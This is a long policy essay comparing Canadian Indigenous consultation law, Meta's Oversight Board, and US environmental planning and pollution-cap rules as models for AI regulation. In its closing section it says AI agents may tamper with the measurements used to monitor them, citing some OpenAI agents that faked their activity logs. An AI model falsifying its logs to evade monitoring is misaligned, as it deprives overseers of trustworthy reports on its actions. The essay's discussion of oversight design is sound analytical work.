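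Governments can also have trouble determining whom to consult. In November 2026 British Columbia's Supreme Court ordered the province to reconsider a ruling on a huge gold mine and to consult the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation (TSKLH). The Nisga'a and Tahltan nations, who support the mine, say the TSKLH have no rights there. Global News' *Court setback for major mining project in B.C.’s Golden Triangle* reports their complaint that the province's approach encourages groups with "marginal or speculative claims" and disrespects the proper holders of treaty rights. The TSKLH's lawyer replies that the province's own assessment placed the mine's waste site in TSKLH territory, and that the nation doesn't oppose the mine and wants only to take part.

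Under the Haida ruling, a credible claim is enough to trigger the duty to consult, so the province doesn't have to decide who is right before consulting the TSKLH. This is a practical advantage, though the Nisga'a, who settled their own claims by treaty, have some reason to resent it.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, sets a higher standard than the duty to consult, which requires a government to make a reasonable effort to address concerns. Under the declaration, governments should obtain a people's free, prior and informed consent for certain decisions. This means agreement given without pressure, before the decision and with the relevant facts. The standard makes agreement the goal and, on its strictest reading, a condition of going ahead.

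In 2019, British Columbia's legislature voted unanimously for a law, known as DRIPA, that commits the province to align its laws with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Parliament passed a federal act endorsing the Declaration in 2021. Neither law settled what consent requires in a particular case, and the courts have been working on that since.

The main federal case concerns a dump for low-level nuclear waste at Chalk River, Ontario, which the Kebaowek First Nation opposed. The nuclear regulator approved the dump and decided it had no power to apply the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. In *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025), a Federal Court judge held that the regulator was wrong about its powers. Fasken's *The Federal Court Finds That FPIC Is Not a Veto* (2025) summarises her view of consent as a "right to a robust process"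 rather than a veto. She ordered further consultation aimed at reaching agreement.

On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal overturned her ruling. It held that the 2021 act creates a framework for putting the Declaration into effect later, reasoning that no framework would be needed if the act had already done so. It also held that the duty to align federal law with the Declaration falls on the Government of Canada, which for this purpose does not include the nuclear regulator.

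The judges then applied the Haida test and placed the regulator's duty to consult near the low end of the scale. McMillan's *Federal Court Of Appeal Rules Federal UNDRIP Law Does Not Incorporate UNDRIP* (2026) gives their reasons: the site lies outside the area where Kebaowek claims title, the government took the land in the 1940s, and Kebaowek had not identified any new harm. People living near a planned nuclear waste site might find it odd that a loss of land decades ago reduces what the government owes now.

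Federal approvals therefore do not legally require consent at present. That could change, because in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that the federal act had incorporated the Declaration "into the country's positive law". That statement is hard to reconcile with the appeal ruling, although McMillan notes that the Supreme Court didn't need it to decide the case. JFK Law's *UNDRIP’s Promise Deferred* (2026) asks what Canada's commitment means if it does not change how governments decide. The appeal judges have a good argument from the wording of the act, but JFK Law's question is a fair one for the legislators who passed it.

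British Columbia's Court of Appeal went further in 2025, ruling in *Gitxaala* that the province's way of granting mineral rights was inconsistent with the Declaration. According to Blakes' *La Cour d'appel fédérale détermine que la LDNU ne met pas* (2026), the judges held that DRIPA creates no new substantive rights but takes effect immediately as a guide to interpreting provincial laws. The Supreme Court of Canada expects to hear the province's appeal in 2027.

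DRIPA may soon be repealed. In spring 2026 the premier, David Eby, proposed suspending parts of it for three years but backed down when members of his own party refused to support him, as Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Leaders debate future of DRIPA as B.C. election approaches* (2026) recounts. The Conservatives won the October election after promising to repeal the act, and they plan to do so in the spring session, according to Forseth in *BC Conservatives face a rough ride repealing DRIPA*. Stewart Phillip, president of the Union of BC Indian Chiefs, called that "a declaration of war". Repeal would remove the province's commitment to consent but not the duty to consult, which rests on the constitution, so an ordinary law can't abolish it.

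On 3 December 2026 the House of Commons passed Bill C-39, which would let the federal government approve some projects in designated areas in advance. The bill still needs the Senate's approval. According to NetNewsLedger's *Commons passes major-projects bill as First Nations seek more time* (2026), Prime Minister Mark Carney says that the duty to consult would remain, while the Assembly of First Nations wants the government to withdraw the bill and says that First Nations had no hearing on its amended text. First Nations will find it hard to sue over the lack of a hearing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the duty does not apply to making laws. They could challenge a particular approval in court, and the Haida ruling would help them argue that consultation must come before the approval.

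### Wonder Valley

The duty now affects AI directly through Wonder Valley, a data-centre campus planned south of Grande Prairie, Alberta. Investor Kevin O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital, is backing the project, which has an estimated cost of C$70 billion. At its full 7.5 gigawatts, the campus would use about 66 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, nearly three-quarters of what Alberta consumed in 2025.

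The Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has about 4,000 members, who hunt, trap and fish in the area under Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement with the Crown. The Nation relies on rights Canada has already recognised by treaty, unlike the Haida in 2004. The dispute is over which decisions affect those rights and how much consultation each requires.

Its first case concerns water. In 2021 Alberta transferred the site, which had been provincial land, to a local authority, the Municipal District of Greenview, over the Nation's objections. Appel reports in *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court* that in 2023 the municipality applied for 24 million cubic metres of water a year, the amount the finished campus would need, and Alberta said this would require consultation with the Nation. In February 2024 the municipality received a preliminary certificate for that amount, although nobody had notified or consulted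 the Nation. That November the municipality applied for a licence for 6 million cubic metres. Alberta decided it could grant this without consultation, and did so.

The Nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, accuses the province of using the municipality to avoid its duty. The smaller application doesn't prove an intention to avoid consultation, because a project that grows in stages may need its water in stages. But Alberta did approve the first quarter of the water without talking to the people it had said it would have to consult about the whole. If the judge sees it this way, the reasoning about cutting permits in the Haida case would count against the province.

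O'Leary Digital says it has tried to consult the Nation in good faith. Less than a week before the public announcement in December 2024, it wrote to ask for a meeting. When they met in January 2025, according to Sunshine, the company's Paul Palandjian told him that there was "no project" yet. Provincial officials repeated this in April. A First Nation has very little to be consulted about when the developer and the province say that an announced project does not exist yet.

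The Nation asked a court to review the licence that same month, and O'Leary Digital tried to have the case thrown out, arguing that the Nation should have served it with the papers. On 13 August 2026 Justice Parminder Johal refused. *Canadian tribe claims victory in first battle* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that the company had shown the court only five of the 59 pages of its purchase agreement with the municipality, and that he found its connection to the licence "both contingent and speculative". He also refused to let the company join the case. The ruling does not decide whether Alberta had to consult, and *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front* (Walker, 2026) reports that the company has appealed.

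The Nation has since filed two more challenges. One contests Alberta's decision to exempt Wonder Valley from an environmental impact assessment. In the other, the Nation says that Alberta chose the lowest level of consultation and gave it 15 working days to respond to the project plans. Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, says that such assessments are for projects with uncertain effects, whereas data centres and gas power plants use known technology. HeadTopics' *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation Sues Alberta Over Wonder Valley Data Centre* reports his argument and quotes David Wright, a University of Calgary law professor, who thinks that assessing such projects at the outset would probably be more efficient than risking litigation. Even if Glubish is right about assessments, his argument doesn't answer the consultation claim, because a predictable loss of water can still harm a treaty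 right.

Palandjian said that the two newer challenges are directed at the government and that O'Leary Digital respects the Nation's right to bring them. The government is the correct legal target because the company owes no duty to consult. But like Weyerhaeuser, the company could lose permits if Alberta did not consult properly.

The water case was due for a hearing in December 2026. If the Nation wins, the judge will probably cancel the licence and leave Alberta to consult and decide again. Alberta could then issue the same licence, much as Cabinet approved Trans Mountain a second time. The Nation has also asked the federal government to assess the project, and O'Leary Digital says it would cooperate. A federal assessment is uncertain too, because Alberta's Court of Appeal gave a non-binding opinion in October 2026 that the federal assessment law intrudes on the provinces' powers, according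 to Canadian Mining Journal's *St. Barbara to challenge decision about its Nova Scotia gold project*.

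## Meta's Oversight Board

Courts require Canadian governments to consult Indigenous peoples, but no court or legislature required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to answer to its Oversight Board. Meta designed the Board itself, and the members began work in 2020. They are academics, former journalists and civil society figures, and they can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board will weigh in on Meta's new hate speech policies*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, once said the company "should not make so many important decisions about free expression and safety" on its own.

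### A trust that Meta can't empty

A company that promises to obey a panel can usually disband it. Meta made this harder by putting money out of its own reach. In October 2019 it set up a trust in Delaware, which Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) describes as a "Non-Charitable Purpose Trust". An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it, whereas a purpose trust serves only a goal, in this case to fund and protect independent decisions about content on online platforms. Business Law Today (2019) explains that Delaware law lets the founder divide the trustees' roles and alter their duties, so Meta could choose quite precisely how much control to give away.

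Under the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2026) publishes, Meta can't revoke the trust or take back the money it has already paid in. If the trustees decide that the trust's purpose has become impossible, the remaining money goes to organisations that protect free expression. A company owned by the trust employs the Board's staff and pays its members, so Meta can't dock a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling. OpenAI's safety committee, by comparison, is a committee of the nonprofit's own board.

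Meta kept control over who the trustees are. It appoints three to six individual trustees, who each earn at least $200,000 a year. A trustee's first term lasts two years and later terms last three. Meta can tell a trustee to resign, without giving a reason, in the last six months of any term or the first twelve months of a renewed one. An amendment in December 2025 lengthened the second window from six months to twelve, so Meta can now dismiss a trustee without cause during half of each renewed term. A trustee who wants to stay therefore has some reason to keep Meta happy. Trustees have no say in cases, but they approve the Board's budget and appoint its members.

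Meta has less influence over the members. It chose the first co-chairs and then picked the other original members jointly with them. Since then, under the Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a committee of the Board has selected candidates and the trustees have formally appointed them. Anyone, including Meta, can suggest candidates. Members serve at most three three-year terms, and the trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide a case.

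### What Meta has to do

A user who has lost an appeal to Meta has 15 days to ask the Board for a review. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and a panel of five usually aims to decide within 90 days. Under the Oversight Board's (2025) bylaws, Meta must then restore or remove the post within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the technical capacity.

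The Board can attach recommendations about Meta's rules. These create only a process obligation for Meta, which must consider them and publish a response within 60 days. Facebook (2020) originally promised to reply within 30 days.

A case about Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, shows the difference between the Board's binding orders and its recommendations. In 2023 the Board ordered Meta to take down a video in which he threatened opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video and declined to suspend the accounts, which met its obligations to follow the order and respond to the recommendation.

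The parts of the arrangement are not equally hard to undo:

| Part of the arrangement | Who can change it |
| --- | --- |
| Money already in the trust | Meta can't take it back, though it may swap assets for others of equal value |
| Future money | Meta alone, beyond what it has already promised |
| The duty to obey rulings | Meta, most of the trustees and most of the Board must all agree |
| The 60-day deadline for replies | Meta, after consulting the Board, if the trustees consent |
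| The content rules that the Board applies | Meta alone |

The charter describes rulings on posts as "binding", but it gives users no right to sue if Meta ignores one. In the trust agreement, Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the Board's decisions on content. If the trustees tried to enforce a ruling in a Delaware court, that wording would not help them. If "binding" means enforceable by an outsider, the gift of money is the most binding part of the arrangement. Meta's compliance with rulings depends mostly on its concern for its reputation.

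### Counting what Meta carried out

Meta has nonetheless obeyed rulings that went against it. In January 2021 the Board published its first five decisions and overturned Meta in four of them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That month Meta also asked the Board to review its suspension of Donald Trump after the Capitol riot. The Board upheld the suspension but objected that it had no end date, and Meta then limited it to two years.

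It is harder to say how often Meta follows the Board's recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74% of them, or about 235, are implemented, in progress or what "Meta reports as work it already does". Recommendations in the last category may have changed nothing, and those in progress may stall. The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), gives an older figure of 60% of more than 250 recommendations, counting only those implemented or in progress. Some of the increase from 60% to 74% may therefore come from the wider definition.

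Meta also makes the first assessment of its own progress, assigning a status to each recommendation in its half-yearly reports. In a recent appendix, it tracks similar recommendations from three separate cases as one piece of work. This is a sensible way to manage the work, but the Board had to ask for much the same thing three times. Both organisations would like the share of recommendations implemented to be high, and neither one's figure measures how much a change mattered to users.

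Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered content after the Board's advice. It also tells more users when it has restricted a post because a government reported it as illegal. Meta reports that notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year, and approach 100% for content that violates local law (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, so it takes the duty to reply seriously.

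### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and instead let users add context to posts through "Community Notes". Meta also loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender identity, and stopped looking proactively for many kinds of violation, acting on these only when a user reported them. Zuckerberg said that earlier moderation had led to "too much censorship". Fortune (2025) described the changes as part of an effort to mend relations with the new administration.

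These were probably the most important changes to Meta's rules since the Board began work, and Meta did not consult the Board first. In a polite initial statement, the Board acknowledged that many Americans thought the old system was politically biased. It also said it hoped to learn the details of the new approach from Meta over the following weeks, which suggests it had not reviewed the plans beforehand.

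The Board had no power to review the announcement itself, but it had four open cases about hate speech and used them to examine the new rules. On 23 April it published 11 decisions. In *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without saying publicly whether it had studied their effect on human rights. The Board made 17 recommendations, including that Meta assess how the new rules affected groups such as immigrants and LGBTQIA+ people, report to the Board every six months, and keep checking whether Community Notes worked as well as fact-checking.

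The new rules did not change the outcome of any of the 11 cases. The Board ordered Meta to remove three posts that supported violence during the 2024 riots in Britain, and a majority ordered it to remove two posts about migrants. A majority let Meta leave up two videos criticising transgender women's use of women's bathrooms and participation in sport. The Board applied human rights standards as well as Meta's rules, so Meta couldn't decide every case in advance by rewriting the rules. But each order covered only a particular post and close copies of it.

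Meta appears to have breached no specific obligation in January. Under the charter, Meta "may" ask the Board for policy advice. Critics could cite another clause, on Meta's relationship with the Board, which states that Meta "will" seek such opinions. But it does not specify which subjects Meta must raise or when, and Meta had sought opinions on other matters. The "regular procedure" in the Board's complaint was Meta's own process for developing policy, and Meta's promise to respect the United Nations' principles on business and human rights is voluntary.

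The process covered individual decisions thoroughly and left the general rules to Meta. Oliver Hart's theory of incomplete contracts would predict this, since the owner keeps control over whatever the contract does not assign. Users who thought the Board had a say over the rules were mistaken, although Zuckerberg's statements about not deciding alone had encouraged that belief. A duty to consult before any major change, like the one Canadian governments owe Indigenous peoples, would have given the Board a chance to object in time, though Meta could still have gone ahead.

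Meta kept the American changes, which it had made without consulting the Board, but later in 2025 it asked the Board how to take Community Notes to other countries. In March 2026 the Board advised that the notes "are not a proper substitute" for fact-checking and could pose serious human rights risks if Meta expanded them worldwide. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) gives some support for this. It reports that users in the United States published about 900 notes in the first six months, while Meta used professional fact-checks to label roughly 35 million posts in the European Union over the same period. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because software copies one fact-check onto many matching posts, but the gap is too large for that to explain it fully.

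### Money until 2028

Meta committed $130 million when the Board launched and another $150 million in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that the company had told members it might stop paying after 2028. Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the Board, and staff expected layoffs.

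On 28 May the Board announced a compromise. Meta would add $13 million, enough to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. That is less than half of what Meta had promised for each of the previous three years. Co-chair Carozza writes in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta also renewed its promises to refer difficult cases, consult on broad policy questions and respond publicly to recommendations.

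The trust worked as designed: Meta could not recover what it had paid. But the Board spends tens of millions of dollars a year and needs new money, and under the trust agreement the trustees can only recommend a sum, which Meta may refuse in its "sole and absolute discretion". Members who criticise Meta in 2027 will know that it has yet to decide on funding for 2029. An initial endowment large enough to fund the Board from investment income would have removed most of that pressure. At a yearly cost of $30 million and a return of 4%, this would have required $750 million.

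### AI on the platform and AI elsewhere

The Board deals with AI mainly through ordinary cases about posts. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board ordered Meta in September 2026 to remove a deepfake of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*, reports that the Board called Meta's rules on such material "consistently and fundamentally inadequate". The Board also wants Meta to prioritize AI-generated content that users report.

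The board's authority does not seem to extend to Meta's AI models. Its bylaws let it review posts, photos, videos and comments that users create, but not private messages. It can therefore review a fake video that someone uploads to Facebook, but probably not an answer that Meta's chatbot gives in a private conversation.

The Board has studied AI models but has no power over them. In July 2026 it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect speech better. The research is useful, but a university could have done it, and the providers don't have to respond.

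Board members would like to advise AI companies more formally, but Quartz (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Meta will allow this. Meta's permission matters because the trustees need its consent to move money to another trust, and apparently also to form a new company. Platformer mentions a possible split in which the trust would create a body to serve other platforms, which Meta could probably also block. The Board admits in *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* that no other social media company has adopted the model, and writes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

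### Whose board is it?

Meta chose the Oversight Board's first members, who chose the rest. Users did not choose any of them, and no government created the Board. Critics can also object that it hears only a tiny share of disputes and selects them itself. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, researchers have complained that its remit excludes matters such as advertising, algorithms and Meta's use of personal data, which may affect users more than a decision about any one post.

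Government control of moderation would have its own problems. About 95% of Meta's users live outside the United States, so an American regulator would have no better claim to speak for them, and some governments would use their control to silence opponents. The Board publishes its reasons and dissents, invites comments (more than 1,000 people and organisations responded on the April 2025 cases) and must have members from seven regions. A user who loses a case gets an explanation from people whom Meta can't fire for their answer. That is a good reason to prefer the Board's decision about a post to Meta's own, but it doesn't give the Board a right to govern.

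Meta's compliance with the Board's rulings is weak evidence of the Board's authority. Restoring one post costs the company almost nothing, and a ruling lets it tell angry politicians that someone else made the decision. Compliance would be better evidence if it had been expensive for Meta, but the Board can only advise on the expensive questions.

The election disputes of October 2026 showed the limits of that authority. Meta had deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and some advertisements for Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was days from a runoff vote. Meta blamed automated systems and technical errors. On 20 October the Board's co-chairs criticised "recurrent enforcement failures" and urged Meta to be more transparent, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurrent' failures in election content moderation* (2026).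 By then Meta had apologised to No Kings, and Brazil's top electoral court had, the day before, given the company 24 hours to prove that it was treating both candidates equally.

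## Environmental planning and review laws in the United States

American environmental law offers better evidence than Meta's Oversight Board on whether process obligations work, because it has included both them and fixed limits for decades, and researchers have tried to measure what each achieved.

### Plans that nobody has to carry out

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to release fewer toxic chemicals. Factories had to review their production, set reduction goals and file public progress reports, but they did not have to meet the goals. Researchers call this management-based regulation because the government requires a firm to manage a risk without prescribing the method or the result. California's SB 53 similarly has AI developers write their own safety frameworks, but it also requires them to follow those frameworks.

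Requiring a firm to write a plan that it is free to ignore can still reduce pollution, perhaps because the review reveals savings that managers have never looked for. Suppose a factory washes metal parts in a toxic solvent, and the compulsory review shows that a water-based cleaner would pay for itself within two years. The factory will probably switch. Another factory may find that switching would ruin its product, so it files a plan and changes nothing. Both factories have complied, and the reduction comes from the one that could make it more cheaply. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report of a Harvard research project, consider this an advantage of such laws.

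The main test of the idea came out of the same project. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which large plants must publicly report their annual releases of each listed chemical. She compared changes in releases at plants that had to plan with changes at other plants. A recession or a new federal rule would affect both groups, so its effects should not be mistaken for those of the planning laws. She also allowed for differences in plants, states' other regulations and residents' attitudes to the environment.

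Plants under planning laws cut their releases by 30% more than plants without them, according to Stavins and Miller. Plants under these laws were also much more likely to prevent pollution at its source, for example by replacing a chemical. But about six years after a state adopted its law, Bennear could no longer find a reliable difference between the two groups.

### What else could explain the 30%

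The states Bennear studied chose to adopt their planning laws. A state that requires factories to plan may also start inspecting them more often in the same year, and a statistical comparison can adjust only for recorded changes.

The laws also combined planning with publicity, so some plants may have cut releases because neighbours and rivals could read their reports. Disclosure alone probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because plants in every state already had to report to the federal inventory. Stavins and Miller found that chlorine manufacturers were no more likely to adopt cleaner technology or close dirty plants if they had to report to the inventory. Older plants closed partly because regulation of paper mills and other customers reduced demand for chlorine. These findings may not apply to other industries, because chlorine manufacturing is unusual.

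A bigger problem is that plants estimate their own releases and report a chemical only if they use more than a set amount of it. Stavins and Miller describe a plant that releases 500 pounds of each of two chemicals in 1992. In 1993 it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dropped below the threshold. Its reported total falls from 1,000 pounds to 495, but the true figure could still be 995. Stavins and Miller estimate that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may have come from this effect.

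All plants face the federal thresholds, so this distorts Bennear's comparison only if the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to get below them. The laws may well have done so, since a plant that stopped reporting a chemical could also avoid planning for it. Some of the 30% may therefore reflect missing reports rather than lower releases.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect from a different set of state measures, mostly technical advice, grants, awards and reporting fees. They followed nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and found that state programmes cut average releases by 11% to 15%. Some states had also set reduction targets of 30% to 80%, but with no penalty for missing them.

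Bui and Kapon also found that plants learned from programmes in other states, mainly through their own industry. Bennear's estimate could therefore be too low, because plants in her comparison group may have picked up ideas from plants that had to plan. But it could be too high if the planning states also gave their factories more advice than other states did.

*The Impact of Pollution Prevention*, a later plant-level study, found that a typical project to reduce pollution at its source cut releases of the targeted chemical by 9% to 16% in its first year, which supports the idea that the changes plants made were real. Coglianese and Crum (2025) provide some further support in *Leashes, not guardrails*, citing research in which foodborne illness fell after regulators required food companies to identify hazards and plan how to control them. Planning duties probably reduce harm for a while,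 though perhaps by less than 30%.

### When a plan becomes paperwork

The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) offers an explanation for why the effect fades. A compulsory plan makes managers think about problems they had ignored, but once they have fixed the easy ones, the next plan is harder to turn into action. Offshore oil workers call the result "pencil-whipping", meaning extensive documents that have little to do with practice. Some small firms stored hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below a threshold for risk planning, which increased the danger because some of the new storage was unsafe.

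Regulators can resist this decline, but they need skilled staff to do it. Britain and Norway require offshore oil operators to satisfy a regulator, before starting work, that their safety plans rest on rigorous analysis. British officials then spend days on a platform checking whether workers follow the plan. The two countries have relatively large regulatory staffs for fewer than 500 installations. The American offshore regulator has about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 installations, and they were used to working through checklists, so it requires companies to hire independent auditors. It still has to judge whether the auditors are competent. Canada's pipeline regulator can take almost a year to audit one company's management systems.

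Regulators also rarely rely on plans alone. The National Academies observe that regulators tend to combine management duties with specific rules for known dangers. For example, American pipeline operators must write their own plans to prevent damage, but they must also all take part in a system that people can call before they dig.

### A review that dictates no outcome

*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) likens planning duties on firms to those the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has imposed on the federal government since 1970. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project that could significantly affect the environment, it must publish an environmental impact statement describing the likely effects and the alternatives. The agency must also respond to comments on a draft of the statement.

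The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) is the leading case on what the Act requires. A company wanted to build a ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. The Forest Service's study recommended a permit for a 16-lift ski area, although officials expected nearby development to harm a large herd of mule deer. According to HistoryLink, the study had no fully developed plan for reducing the damage, and four environmental groups challenged it. An appeals court agreed with them that the Forest Service had to work out the necessary protections before granting the permit.

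The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an agency must discuss how it could reduce the harm, because otherwise nobody could judge how serious the harm would be, but it does not have to adopt a plan to reduce it. The state and county also controlled many of the measures that would have protected the deer, and the Court saw no sense in making the Forest Service wait for them to act. The Act requires an agency to make an informed decision but allows a bad one, and the Court wrote that the Forest Service could have granted the permit even if it expected the whole herd to die. The Court also held that an agency need not analyse the worst case when information is missing.

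*NEPA: Not So Well at Twenty (1990)* criticized the Court for never ruling in favour of a broader reading of the Act in two decades. That pattern has continued, but the statute's wording gives the Court a strong argument, because Congress listed what a statement must contain but did not say what an agency must do about it.

### How far courts now defer

In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to be less strict when reviewing environmental impact statements. The case was about a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal railway regulator had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found it inadequate because it did not fully study the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The justices disagreed, 8 to 0, according to a legal publisher's summary, ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition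 v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). They held that the regulator did not have to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway.

Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* explains that the ruling also requires judges in future cases to accept an agency's choices about scope, alternatives and detail if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". A flawed statement no longer guarantees that a project stops. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a judge may send the statement back for more work while leaving the approval in force.

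Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, thought judges had turned a modest procedural law into an obstacle to building. His view had some basis, since opponents can use a gap in a long review to delay a project they dislike for other reasons. But the threat of losing an approval makes an agency take its review seriously. For example, losing the first Trans Mountain approval made the Canadian government change how it consulted. An American agency must still write a review, but it now has less to fear if that review is thin.

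### Changed decisions, delay and cost

NEPA's effect on agency decisions is much harder to measure than the effect of the planning laws. The Act covered every federal agency from the start, so there is no exempt group for comparison. Agencies also drop or redesign bad proposals before publishing anything, and those improvements leave little evidence.

Some officials have credited the Act with better decisions. In 1992 the Energy Secretary, James Watkins, told Congress that a review had kept his department from being rushed into the wrong technology for a new reactor to make material for nuclear weapons. An agency can avoid a full impact statement if it shows that a project will have no significant effect, which gives it a reason to move a road away from a wetland or promise other protections. These changes are probably the Act's largest practical effect. They resemble the response to reporting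 thresholds, except that here an agency often has to reduce the harm to get below the threshold. An agency can still understate the harm, and nobody knows how often that happens.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), found that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, with a median of three and a half. NEPA did not cause all of this delay, because those years include time that agencies and developers spent waiting for money, changing designs or getting permits under other laws. In 2023, Congress set a two-year limit for most statements.

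The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2014 that full statements made up less than 1% of reviews, and that about 95% of reviews used a short procedure for routine actions. It also found that most agencies did not track what their reviews cost. The Department of Energy did, and its median payment to contractors for a full statement was $1.4 million, though a few statements cost far more.

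Lawsuits add to the delay, although agencies usually win. They won about 80% of the appeals decided between 2013 and 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting. A project can also fail after its supporters have won in court, as with the Methow ski resort, which never opened.

### The cap on sulphur dioxide

Unlike NEPA, the Clean Air Act sets substantive limits on pollution, a contrast that Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Instructs Courts to Provide Substantial Deference to Agencies* also draws. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to deal with acid rain, which forms when sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants reacts with water in the air. The amendments capped the plants' total sulphur dioxide emissions at 8.95 million tons a year from 2010, about half their 1980 level. Limits applied to 110 of the dirtiest plants from 1995 and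 to most others from 2000.

The government gave plants allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let them trade the allowances. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't. Like a planning law, this let each company choose its method, but it also fixed total emissions.

A breach was easy to prove and expensive. A plant that held 50,000 allowances and emitted 52,000 tons would owe $2,000 for each extra ton, or $4 million, and lose 2,000 of the next year's allowances. The $2,000 rate rose with inflation. In the 1990s a company could usually buy an allowance for less than $200, so hardly anyone chose to pay the penalty.

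Emissions from power plants fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated about a quarter more electricity from coal. By 2007 they were below the 2010 cap. Compliance was almost complete, and the programme cost much less than many people had predicted. Cheaper rail transport also contributed to the fall by making low-sulphur coal from Wyoming attractive to plants, some of which might have switched to it without the programme. Later and stricter rules, along with cheap natural gas, explain much of the fall after 2010.

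A numerical limit was workable here for three reasons. Scientists could measure the harmful substance and link it to damage downwind. Regulators knew where it came from, since power plants are large, few and hard to hide. And every plant had to measure its emissions continuously with instruments in its chimneys. If an instrument failed, the rules required deliberately high estimates for the missing data, so a company gained nothing by leaving it broken.

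Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions mainly to protect lakes and forests, but economists later found that most of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which the gas also forms. The cap worked despite this misjudgement because sulphur dioxide caused both harms.

Other fixed limits have done less well. Gray and Shadbegian studied about 150 paper mills after a 1998 federal rule. Chloroform releases fell by almost exactly the 99% that the government had predicted, but the reductions in toxic air pollutants were smaller and not always statistically significant. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* examined federal limits on toxic air pollution in other industries and found little or no extra reduction in three of them. A fixed limit doesn't guarantee a measurable reduction, particularly when companies have already made most of the cuts or poor data hide the effect.

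### Which conditions hold for AI

A fixed limit will usually work better than a planning duty when a regulator knows the sources, can monitor them, and can measure something closely tied to the harm. The National Academies cite mercury from power plants as an example. They warn that industrial catastrophes are different because many combinations of small failures can cause them, and no single measurement captures the risk.

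Catastrophic AI risk does not meet the first condition. A ton of sulphur dioxide does known damage, but a score on a hacking test is only an indirect sign of harm that may never happen. Legislators could instead write a broad outcome standard, such as a ban on unreasonable risk, but the National Academies report that New Zealand's similar standards for buildings were so vague that officials struggled to enforce them.

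The second condition partly holds. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and regulators know who they are. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can modify and run a copy.

Developers can continuously monitor activity inside their own systems, and this is the condition they could do most to meet. But unlike power plant exhaust, AI agents may be able to tamper with the measurements, and monitoring is unreliable if they can fake their activity logs, as some of OpenAI's did.

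Computing power meets the last two conditions much better, since few companies use enormous amounts of it and those companies can meter their use. But a cap on it would limit something only loosely related to danger, because developers have found other ways to make models more capable. The National Academies call this the "streetlight effect", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

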